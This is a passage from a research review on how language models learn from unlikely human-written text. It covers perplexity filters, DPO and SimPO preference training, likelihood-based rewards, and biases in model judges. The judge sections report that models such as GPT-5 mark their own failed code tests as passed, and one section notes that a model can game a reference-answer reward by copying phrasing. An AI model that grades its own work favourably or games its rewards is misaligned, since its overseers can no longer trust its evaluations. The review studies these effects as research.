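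Several tests support this explanation and indicate that the student still had the ability but no longer used it by default. A little training on ordinary chat answers the student had written before the experiment usually restored most of its performance. Starting a solution with a few words from the original student also helped. In another test, the researchers trained a student on its own answers under one tag and another model's answers under a second tag. The student got worse at maths only when the prompt contained the second tag.

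The weak correlation with perplexity makes more sense if high perplexity comes partly from variety in the text. If a student already spreads its probability evenly over a thousand three-digit numbers, its loss on each number is 6.9 nats, but over many lists the updates to its weights largely cancel out, so very unlikely text changes the student little. A chat answer may have lower perplexity but consistently move the student towards another model's habits. Perplexity can therefore be higher for the text that does less harm.

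All the teachers in these experiments were language models, so the results apply to human demonstrations only by analogy. They also concern the loss of old abilities, whereas Ren and colleagues mainly measured how well models learned a new task. The two sets of findings are compatible if a paraphrase with high perplexity also disrupts a model's reasoning. On this account, human solutions are bad training data for maths when they lead a model to reason in a way that works better for people than for the model, and low likelihood is a rough symptom of that mismatch.

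### Learning to write like a novelist

Sui found that post-training significantly widened the gap in surprise between professional writing and models' continuations in at least 18 of 22 combinations of model family and dataset. If models could not learn from unlikely text, fiction by distinctive authors would therefore be among the hardest things to teach a post-trained model.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading US creative writing programmes. Each chose from a list of 50 acclaimed authors and wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the chosen author's style. The instructions contained 20 excerpts by the author and descriptions of the style and the passage's intended content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

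The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's text. On average, fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as the prompts did.

The writers judged pairs of passages without knowing who had written them, and never judged their own. A separate group of 131 readers also judged pairs blind. The table shows how often a majority of a pair's judges chose the machine-written passage.

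| Judges | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Which is better written? | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Other readers | Which is better written? | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Other readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The writers preferred human work in 82.7 per cent of pairs when the models had only been shown 20 excerpts, but they preferred the machine's work after fine-tuning changed the models' weights. In a companion analysis, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports that the detector Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted models' passages and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned models'. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91 per cent and none, respectively.

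Fine-tuning also changed the passages, which matters because evading a detector proves little on its own. Clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of the link between a high detector score and the writers' dislike in the prompted models' passages, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning.

The result for quality is less secure than the result for style. Each fine-tuned model supplied one passage, which the judges compared with three human ones, so the 90 pairs contain only 30 machine-written texts. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' analysis of the individual judgments, the writers' odds of choosing the machine's passage were 1.87 to 1 for quality (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.02) and about 8 to 1 for style. The human competitors were also imitating someone else, so the experiment doesn't show that the models wrote as well as the original authors. The passages were at most 450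 words long, which is too short to test plot or structure.

The authors' books may also have been less new to GPT-4o than their style suggests. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning models on real authors' books restored their recall of other books that were probably in their pre-training data, whereas fine-tuning on machine-written stories barely did. Fine-tuning might likewise have recovered styles that post-training had suppressed in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's models. This explanation fits their finding that the preference for the machine's passages had almost no relation to how much text an author's collected works provided for training. The models were not simply reciting, since the researchers kept the target passages out of training and found little overlap with them in the output. But the experiment doesn't show whether a model could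 learn equally well from a writer it had never encountered.

### Why maths and fiction give different answers

When a model solves a maths problem, it relies on the steps it writes out to reach the answer. If it learns to write as briefly as an expert, it leaves out steps it needs, so its score can fall even though it has imitated the expert successfully. In fiction, the style is what the model is meant to learn and no calculation depends on the text, so successful imitation can raise its score.

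The studies also measured success differently. Mendes and colleagues tested whether the model could solve new problems. Had they asked readers which solutions looked more like an expert's, the model trained on human solutions might have won easily. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked readers for their preferences, which don't show whether the fine-tuned models got worse at other tasks. The May 2026 experiments suggest that these models might have become worse at maths.

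The amount of data probably matters less than it first appears. The human algebra solutions in the 2024 experiments came to about 160,000 tokens, and Du and colleagues' volunteers wrote a similar amount. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of imitating an author at 81 dollars, including 3 dollars for generating text. At 25 dollars per million training tokens, the remaining 78 dollars covers about 3 million tokens, counting any repeated passes. But Du and colleagues' model processed even more, because they made 50 passes over their data. And a similar quantity of machine-written traces was enough to transform that model.

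Consistency is a more promising explanation. An author's collected works come from one person, whereas the volunteers explained things in different ways. Training on one mathematician's solutions might therefore work better than training on many people's, even if both sets were equally unlikely under the model. None of these experiments compared the two. A test would have to use the same problems and level of detail for both, because a model trained on a single author who skips steps would learn to skip them consistently.

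The experiments, on competition maths and literary fiction, also leave out everyday questions, which are the most common use of an assistant. A useful answer to these needs sound content and a suitable style, but often little written calculation. The LIMA model learned to answer such questions from a small set of mostly human-written examples, but it started as a base model, without the strong habits that reinforcement learning gives today's assistants. If the explanation based on reasoning style is right, human answers to everyday questions could still be good demonstrations for a current model, as long as training on them doesn't change how the model reasons.

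## Which scoring rules penalise a text for being unlikely?

Developers use likelihood to train on demonstrations, choose training texts and decide which answers to reward. A rule that directly compares the likelihoods of two texts penalises an unlikely human text, however good it is. Measuring how much a text's likelihood has changed avoids this penalty, because the text's starting likelihood cancels out. Reward models trained on people's preferences, covered in a later section, contain no likelihood term.

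### Filters for pre-training data

Before pre-training, developers discard much of the text they have collected. One way is to score every document with a language model and keep those whose perplexity lies within set limits:

keep document x if lower limit ≤ perplexity of x ≤ upper limit

*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) cites the Spanish model BERTIN as an example of choosing pre-training text by perplexity.

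An upper limit removes garbled text, but it also removes any good document that the scoring model finds unlikely. How strongly this biases the filter against human writing depends on the scoring model and the collection. Chang and colleagues found that human text was less likely than Llama's in 96 per cent of pairs under Llama 3 and 74 per cent under GPT-2. Suppose that a collection with this overlap is half human and half Llama text, and that a filter keeps the more predictable half. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the filter keeps about 11 per cent of the human texts when Llama 3 does the scoring and 32 per cent when GPT-2 does, compared with 50 per cent for an unbiased filter.

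A lower limit, which removes repetitive text, has the opposite effect. In the same collection, it would remove mostly machine-written text.

### Choosing answers that suit the model

Fine-tuning collections often contain several answers to the same prompt. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, propose a method called GRAPE, which keeps the answer that the base model finds most probable before fine-tuning:

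chosen answer = the candidate y with the highest p(y | prompt)

The team tested GRAPE on about 350,000 prompts from the public training data for Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, with roughly three answers per prompt. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 across several benchmarks after training on the most likely answers, 32.8 after training on randomly chosen ones and 30.8 after training on the least likely. It averaged 34.2 after training on all of the roughly one million answers.

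GRAPE penalises unlikely text because it scores answers by likelihood alone. Any quality check has to come first, and in a separate experiment on maths, coding and logic, Zhang and colleagues discarded the newly generated answers that were wrong. They describe GRAPE's candidate answers as coming from language models, so their results don't show how often it would choose a human answer. That may depend on the kind of text, since GRAPE scores answers with a base model. Under base models, Kang and colleagues found almost no likelihood gap between human and machine text in conversation, whereas Sui found a large one in fiction.

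Training on the most familiar text gave a worse result here too. Mistral 7B averaged 28.4 after training on answers from a fine-tuned copy of itself, compared with 32.7 after training on an existing set of maths, coding and logic answers. The team attributes such losses to reduced variety.

Ren, Chen and Liu object that a text can have low perplexity without resembling anything the model would write. On common-sense questions, Mistral gave deliberately wordy answers a perplexity of 4.9 and GPT-4o's ordinary answers 5.6, although it was unlikely to write such wordy answers itself. The researchers therefore show the model an example of its own writing before scoring:

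self-aligned perplexity of y = perplexity of y, given the prompt and the model's own answer to a different question

They use this score to choose between ways of producing answers, such as asking GPT-4o directly or for step-by-step solutions, and need only about 50 examples of each. Models trained on the chosen data averaged 64.2 per cent accuracy across their tasks, a small gain over the 63.5 per cent from the best single method used for every task. The bias against human writing is probably stronger than with ordinary perplexity, because the score rewards similarity to the model's own style.

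That bias might not hurt results if models learned less from human answers anyway. Ren and colleagues report that human-written explanations were less effective training data than machine-written answers on four datasets covering maths, common sense and coding, which extends their 2024 finding to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. But likelihood can be a poor guide to which text will help. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on text it had generated without a prompt, and separately on similar text from a Llama model. The two collections were almost equally unlikely under the Qwen model, at 9.10 and 9.01 nats per token. Qwen's own text improved its reasoning scores, while Llama's left them flat or lowered them. Both collections were extreme, with perplexities above 8,000, so the result may not carry over to ordinary answers.

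### Two ways to learn from preference pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on preference pairs directly, without the separate reward model of the InstructGPT recipe. Their method, DPO, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, called the reference model, and measures how far each answer's likelihood has moved from it:

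gain of an answer = ln p(answer) under the current model − ln p(answer) under the reference model

implied preference for A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (gain of A − gain of B)))

loss = −ln(implied preference for the answer labelled better)

The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. The formula follows from the objective of the older recipe, which maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best possible model for that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

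p(answer) under the reference model × exp(reward / β)

Solving for the reward gives β times the answer's gain, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Subtracting one reward from another cancels this term and leaves DPO's formula.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and score an answer by its average log-probability per token:

score of an answer = β × ln p(answer) / number of tokens

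implied preference for A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B − γ)))

Here A is the answer labelled better, and γ is a margin by which A's score should exceed the other answer's. SimPO's β is a different setting from DPO's and is usually much larger.

Suppose a person and a model each write a 60-token answer to the same prompt. The table gives the log-likelihood of each answer partway through preference training.

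| Quantity | Human answer | Machine answer | Answer favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, current model | −120 | −60 | Machine |
| Average per token, as in SimPO | −2 | −1 | Machine |
| Log-likelihood, reference model | −125 | −61 | Machine |
| Gain, as in DPO | 5 | 1 | Human |
| Gain when training starts | 0 | 0 | Neither |

With β at 0.1, DPO's implied preference for the human answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60 per cent. It was exactly 50 per cent at the start, when the current and reference models were identical, so DPO initially favours neither answer. The human answer gained more because of the training, and the usual reason would be that people or a judge had labelled it as better. If they had labelled the machine answer as better, that answer would normally have gained more under the same formula.

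SimPO scores the two answers differently before training begins. With β at 2 and γ at 0.5, within the ranges Meng and colleagues recommend, the human answer scores −4 and the machine answer −2. If the human answer is the labelled winner, the implied probability that it is preferred is only about 8 per cent.

SimPO's score has a built-in bias against unlikely text, but the labels still decide the direction of training, and an unlikely winner gets a larger correction. In both methods, the strength of the push on a pair is proportional to 1 minus the implied preference for the labelled winner. SimPO therefore pushes about five times as hard when the human answer is the winner (0.92) as when the machine answer is (0.18). The requirement is severe, because the human answer must become more likely per token than the machine answer by a margin of γ/β, or 0.25 nats. In total, the human answer trails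 by 60 nats and would have to lead by 15.

Meng and colleagues chose this score because a model generates text from its own likelihoods, without a reference model. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard, two tests in which GPT-4 Turbo judges answers. Without division by length, a Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent, because the total log-likelihood penalises longer answers and training overcompensated by making long, repetitive text more probable. The preference pairs in these experiments contained answers from language models, so the results give little evidence of how SimPO would treat human answers.

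### What the reference model does not cancel

DPO scores an answer relative to a reference model, which cancels whatever made the answer unlikely before preference training, such as unusual words or an unfamiliar style. But users get text from the current model alone. In the example, DPO's score favours the human answer, yet the current model is still about e⁶⁰, or 10²⁶, times as likely to produce the machine answer.

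Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove how far DPO must go to reverse such a ranking. The labelled winner becomes the likelier answer only when the loss on the pair falls to

ln(1 + exp(−β × c))

where c is the loser's lead in log-likelihood under the reference model. Here c is 64, so the loss must fall to about 0.0017, compared with 0.69 at the start and 0.51 now. The human answer's gain would have to exceed the machine answer's by 64 nats instead of 4.

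Even perfect training might not reverse the ranking. If 90 per cent of people prefer the human answer, the best possible model under DPO's objective raises that answer's log-likelihood relative to the machine answer's by ln(0.9/0.1)/β, or about 22 nats when β is 0.1. The machine answer would still lead by 42 nats. This limit is partly intentional, since the objective penalises departures from the reference model.

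Actual training falls far short of this optimum. Chen and colleagues tested widely used models that had already been through preference training, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, and most of them gave the preferred answer the higher likelihood in fewer than 60 per cent of pairs. On one dataset, the figures were 40 to 42 per cent for total likelihood and 53 to 54 per cent per token. They also trained three older models with DPO. When the loss on unseen pairs was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Meng and colleagues found that, among training pairs that DPO's score ranked correctly, the preferred answer had the lower average likelihood almost half the time.

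These rankings are a limited guide to what a model writes. If people can answer a question in a thousand equally good ways, a model could write in a human style half the time and still give each human answer a tiny probability, far below that of a single stock answer. Chen and colleagues also found that likelihood rankings and the quality of a model's answers, as judged by GPT-4, improved together only early in training. Later, the rankings kept improving while the answers got worse.

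A developer can instead raise the likelihood of human answers before preference training begins. When no suitable reference model exists, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune one on the preferred answers. If people wrote those answers, fine-tuning makes them more likely, but they may still rank below similar machine answers, which can become more likely too. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on preferred answers did little to improve the rankings.

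### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends on the difference between two gains, so it can fall even when both gains are negative. Suppose the human answer's log-likelihood falls from −125 to −130 while the machine answer's falls from −61 to −70. The gains are −5 and −9, so the difference is again 4 and the implied preference is again 60 per cent. The loss is therefore the same as before, although the model is now less likely to write the human answer than it was before training.

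Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They studied it in a simple setting by training three models to prefer one single-word answer over another, using one prompt at a time. The preferred word's probability fell in every case, by 0.21 to 0.96. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

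This happens because a model represents words as lists of numbers, called vectors, and DPO moves the model's internal state along the difference between the two words' vectors. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so much of each cancels in the subtraction. What remains may point towards some other word, even one with the opposite meaning. In longer answers, displacement is worst when the model's internal representations of the two answers are similar.

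Displacement, a fall in the likelihood of preferred answers during training, can defeat the purpose of that training. In one experiment, training Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihood of preferred answers also falls on prompts outside the training set.

A human answer and a machine answer may differ more than two machine answers do, in which case displacement would be weaker. Razin and colleagues' experiments don't test such pairs. One remedy is to add ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer to the loss:

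new loss = preference loss − λ × ln p(preferred answer)

The constant λ sets the weight of the extra term, which directly counteracts any fall in the preferred answer's likelihood. In the experiment on refusals, removing the pairs with the most similar answers worked better than adding this term.

### Pairs from another writer

A human answer in a preference pair is always off-policy, since the model being trained did not write it. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested in *CROCO* whether being off-policy matters by training EuroLLM-9B with DPO on pairs of its own answers and on pairs from aya, a 3-billion-parameter model. A reward model chose the better answer in each pair. EuroLLM improved by up to 3.6 points with its own answers, in 10 of 14 combinations of language and training method. It gained at most 1.7 points with aya's answers, and often nothing.

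The experiment does not separate the source of the answers from their quality, although the researchers conclude that source matters more. Aya was the weaker model on every language tested. The team also sampled aya at a much lower temperature than EuroLLM (0.1 against 0.7), which would make aya's answers more alike and leave less contrast within each pair. EuroLLM's own answers did not help it more in every language. In Danish, it gained 1.7 points from aya's answers, its best result with them, and 1.1 from its own.

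DPO's formula has no penalty for off-policy text, so any disadvantage depends on the data, and excellent human answers might teach a model more than Aya's did. The disadvantage could arise because the model seldom writes anything like the answers in a preference pair, so learning to distinguish them does little to improve what it does write.

### Rewards based on a reference answer

Reinforcement learning works well for maths because a program can check the final answer. For questions without such a checker, some methods use a reference answer, which a person may have written. The model writes its reasoning and an answer. The training software then replaces that answer with the reference and computes how probable the reference is after the model's reasoning. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable earns a higher reward.

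The simplest reward is the probability itself, as in VeriFree, the method that *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduces:

reward = p(reference answer | prompt, reasoning)

When a question has only one correct answer in one possible wording, using the reference answer's probability as the reward gives the same result on average as checking for an exact match. For long answers, it gives almost no signal. If good reasoning raises the log-likelihood of a 60-token human answer from −120 to −110, the reward rises from about 10⁻⁵² to 10⁻⁴⁸, still practically zero. The same improvement in a short, likely answer could change the reward substantially, so the reward is inherently biased against unlikely answers. The reward also contains a supervised fine-tuning term that raises the probability of the reference answer, but this term is weighted by that same probability. An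 unlikely human answer therefore has very little influence, as with the probability-weighted fine-tuning described earlier.

Using the logarithm removes this problem. *GeneralThinker* (2026) adopts such a reward:

reward = ln p(reference answer | prompt, reasoning)

The human answer's reward is now −110 after the better reasoning and −120 after the worse, a difference of 10. Reinforcement learning commonly compares several attempts at the same prompt, all with the same reference answer. If that answer's wording makes it 50 nats less likely after every attempt, all the rewards fall by 50 and the differences between them stay the same. The penalty therefore cancels as long as training compares attempts only within a prompt.

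*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on maths problems and on questions with long answers. Only log-probability worked well in every setting. On long answers it did about as well as supervised fine-tuning, while rewards based on plain probability, including VeriFree's, produced no improvement.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the average probability of the reference answer's tokens instead, because a single unlikely token can dominate a product. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. The method also subtracts a baseline:

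reward = average token probability with the reasoning − average token probability without it

The software sets negative results to zero. Suppose reasoning raises the average for a human reference answer from 0.30 to 0.45, and for a machine-written one from 0.70 to 0.85. Without the baseline, the rewards would be 0.45 and 0.85. Subtracting the baseline makes both rewards 0.15, because only the increase from reasoning counts, so the human answer is not penalised for its lower absolute likelihood.

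However, RLPR's filter could bring back part of the bias. It drops prompts whose rewards vary little between attempts, since these are usually too easy or too hard. If most of a human answer's tokens reflect personal style, reasoning will hardly change their probabilities, so the rewards will vary little and the filter may remove the prompt.

RLPR averaged 53.6 per cent on seven reasoning benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 52.6 for training with a rule-based checker and 49.4 for Yu and colleagues' reproduction of VeriFree. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that their results vary between papers that grade answers differently.

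Subtracting a baseline does not solve the problem of paraphrase. If the model reasons its way to the right conclusion but would word it differently from the human reference, the reference answer's probability may barely rise. *Checking the Checkers* notes that rewards based on probability still give correct paraphrases too little credit. The reference answer then works as a target for wording as well as content, so a model can get a higher reward by preparing to write the person's exact phrases. This is an error in the reward for a factual question, but it may be what the developer wants for a demonstration whose style is worth copying.

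## Do model judges prefer machine-written text because it is familiar?

The rules in the previous section compare likelihoods through an explicit formula. A model judge has no such formula, so any penalty for unlikely text must be learned in training, and researchers can detect it only by experiment.

Those experiments concern three claims that are easy to confuse: that judges overrate their own text (self-preference), that they overrate machine text in general (machine preference), and that familiarity causes one or both. Suppose a judge picks its own essays over human ones 80 per cent of the time, and picks other models' essays over human ones just as often. It shows no self-preference but may have a strong machine preference. Either preference could also come from something other than familiarity, such as a preference for long answers or tidy formatting.

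### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles with human-written summaries from each of two collections, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise the same articles. They then showed each model its own summary alongside one from another source, in both orders, and asked either which summary was better or which one the model had written.

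GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and they also preferred their own most strongly when the alternative was human. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the other two models. Some apparent self-recognition may therefore be recognition of machine text in general.

The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles, and both became more than 90 per cent accurate. Across many trained versions, a model's preference for its own text rose linearly with its ability to recognise that text. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, followed the same linear trend. The researchers regard this as evidence for their explanation but not proof. One weakness is that the training taught each model to answer "1" or "2"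 by picking out its own summary, and a model might keep doing so when asked which summary is better.

Nobody rated the quality of the summaries, so a model's preference for its own could reflect a real difference in quality. Panickssery and colleagues can partly address this for comparisons between models. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's, they cannot both be right. The human summaries cannot be checked this way, because the people who wrote them did not judge any summaries. Differences in quality could therefore most easily explain the preference for model summaries over human ones, which is the largest in the study.

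Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity instead. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, and had eight of those models judge the same pairs. They measured self-preference as

bias = share of cases where the judge picks its own answer, when people picked it − share of cases where the judge picks the other answer, when people picked that one

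GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference, 0.52, was its bias score, the highest of the eight models. Three models had slightly negative scores.

This measure can show bias even in a judge that is always right. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is better in 95 per cent of pairs and that people vote for the worse answer 10 per cent of the time. They then vote against GPT-4 in 14 per cent of pairs, and about two thirds of those votes are mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with 99 per cent of the votes for GPT-4's answers and 32 per cent of the votes against them, which gives a bias of 0.67. The example is plausible, since people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 per cent of the pairs it judged.

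To test the role of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. As one answer became more predictable than the other, most judges became more likely to choose it, and their choices shifted more than people's did. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, tested separately, showed the same pattern. For four of the six original judges in this test, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. The researchers conclude that self-preference is a by-product of familiarity, since a model's own text has low perplexity under that model.

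The evidence is only a correlation, and answer length could explain it. Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity, and judges often give longer answers higher scores. A judge that scored answers only by length would therefore seem to favour familiar text. The test also left out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because the team could not obtain its probabilities. Language models wrote all the answers, so the study offers no direct evidence about human writing.

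### A taste that models share

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues compared human and machine text directly. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers (their abstracts) and 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote their own descriptions of the same items. Each model then chose between the human description and a machine-written one, with each pair shown in both orders.

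*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, October 2026) rebuilt the results from the study's public records, which contain 21,828 valid choices. On average, the models chose the machine-written text 78 per cent of the time for products, 61 per cent for abstracts and 63 per cent for films. For products, all five models preferred the machine-written descriptions, whereas people preferred the human-written ones by about two to one. Each model chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the 
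models' range was 55 to 76 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for people.

Because the same five models wrote and judged, the data can also show whether each model favoured its own text in particular. A simple average would be misleading here. If GPT-4 writes descriptions that every judge likes, then GPT-4 will like them too, without any self-preference. Żatuchin therefore used a two-way model:

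share choosing the machine text = overall average + writer effect + judge effect + own-text premium

The writer effect is how much more or less often judges choose one model's text than they choose machine text on average. The judge effect is how much more or less often one judge chooses machine text, from any source, than the average judge does. The self-preference premium applies only when the writer and judge are the same model. For example, suppose judges choose machine text 65 per cent of the time on average, they choose GPT-4's text 15 points more often than that, and GPT-4 as a judge chooses machine text 5 points more often than average. Without self-preference, GPT-4 should choose its own text 85 per cent of the time, so only the excess over 85 per cent would be self-preference.

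| Items | Judge's own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | Own-text premium (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 |
| All three | – | – | +1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 |

The overall premium is 1.9 percentage points, and the interval includes zero. For 11 of the 15 sets of machine-written descriptions, the judge that favored them most was not the model that wrote them. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a premium of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI models describe brands and discloses that the question bears on its business, but the underlying counts are public, so others can check the calculation.

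Judges do favour related models in some other settings. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges from four families of open models never scored their own answers. Żatuchin reports that the paper still found an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points for answers from the judge's own family. This advantage is far smaller than the gap of at least 41 points between the models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions.

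A preference for machine text that all judges share is a bigger problem for human demonstrations than self-preference is. Self-preference puts a human answer at a disadvantage only when the judge wrote the competing answer, so a developer can avoid it by choosing a judge from another company, or reduce it by averaging several judges. Suppose five judges each add 10 points to their own text and are otherwise fair. Averaging their scores gives each of the five models a 2-point advantage over a human writer. But if each judge adds 10 points to all machine text, the advantage stays at 10 points no matter how many such judges are averaged.

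### Is predictability the cause?

Wataoka and colleagues found that every judge they measured gave its own answers a lower average perplexity than other models' answers. If judges favoured text strictly according to its predictability, they should therefore have liked their own descriptions best. The near-absence of a preference for their own descriptions is only weak evidence against the familiarity explanation, because machine text in general may be so much more predictable than human text that a model's own text gains little from being slightly more predictable still.

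Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested familiarity where the right answers were known. In rubric-based grading, a judge decides separately whether an answer meets each of a list of criteria. For the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the criteria were tests that a computer could run, so the researchers knew which ones each program had failed. They calculated

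self-preference ratio = share of failed tests that the judge marks as passed in its own code ÷ the same share in unrelated models' code

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Eight of the twelve judges had ratios reliably above 1, including 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. On tests that both GPT-5 and one comparable model had failed, GPT-5's ratio was still between 5 and 12, depending on the other model, so its high ratio was not simply due to its mistakes being subtler.

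The team could also measure perplexity for the nine open models. They divided all the outputs each judge graded into four groups by perplexity and calculated the ratio within each group. In the most predictable group, the ratio was still 1.48. They then asked each judge whether it had written each output. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. This fits the recognition account better than the familiarity account.

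Neither result is conclusive. A quarter of all outputs still covers a range of perplexities, and a judge's own code may be the most predictable within it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the ratio in the most predictable group was only 1.03, so there was hardly any self-preference left to explain. Shared mistakes are another possible cause, since a model that misunderstands a problem while writing a program may misunderstand it the same way while grading and accept the faulty program. It may also be more likely to claim a program as its own if it would have solved the problem that way.

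*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. All ten then scored every set for qualities such as originality and coherence. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a set about half the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

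Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average score, mostly because some models chose sets that nearly every judge rated highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge. They also left out two judges that barely distinguished between sets, with at least 81 per cent of their ratings on every quality falling on two adjacent scores. After these changes, the judges' own sets had an advantage of 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. With those two judges included, the advantage was 0.18 points.

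Next, the team told the judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The judges gave scores 0.43 points higher under the first label, whether or not it was true. Familiarity cannot explain the difference, because the judges saw the same sets under both labels. In a follow-up with full-length research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score.

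Familiarity could still affect judges when there are no labels, even though labels also affect them. Chae and colleagues argue that a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it, so familiarity should have produced self-preference in the unlabelled test. But perplexity depends heavily on wording, and every model chose from the same sentences, which the judges saw in random order. If familiarity works through wording, we would not expect it to produce self-preference in this test.

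Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, studied why judges often choose English answers over answers in other languages, another bias that familiarity might explain. They asked judges to pick the better of two answers to multiple-choice questions, which professionals had translated into 14 languages, and told them to ignore the language. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for multilingual judging, the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring this gives the share of variation in the judge's preferences that predictability accounted for, about 9 to 16 per cent.

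Zhou and colleagues then compared two regressions, one using only perplexity to predict the judge's preference and one that also used the languages of the answers. Adding language improved the prediction, most of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. However, they had GPT-4.1 reword each answer to fit the judge's usual phrasing before computing perplexity, and they acknowledge that errors in this step could make perplexity look less important, and language more important, than they are.

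Familiarity may well influence judges, but it does not account for all their biases. None of these three experiments compared human with machine writing. A direct test would have to change how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same, and none of them did that.

### Is the machine text simply better?

A judge that usually chooses machine text is not biased if the machine text is usually better. This is a strong objection to claims of self-preference bias, where a judge favours its own answers. Żatuchin's review cites Chen, Wei and colleagues, who found that strong judges' preference for their own answers on checkable tasks was mostly justified, because those answers were correct. It also cites a test by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the alternatives.

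Style also matters, however. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference against trusted reference judgments. According to Żatuchin, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. The rewriting should have made little difference if judges responded only to content.

Whether machine text is better than human text depends on who wrote the human text and who is reading it. In experiments described earlier, trained writers mostly preferred human passages to ones from prompted models, while volunteers found ChatGPT's answers more helpful than human ones on slightly more than half of the English questions. To show that a model judge overrates machine text, researchers therefore need people to rate the same texts.

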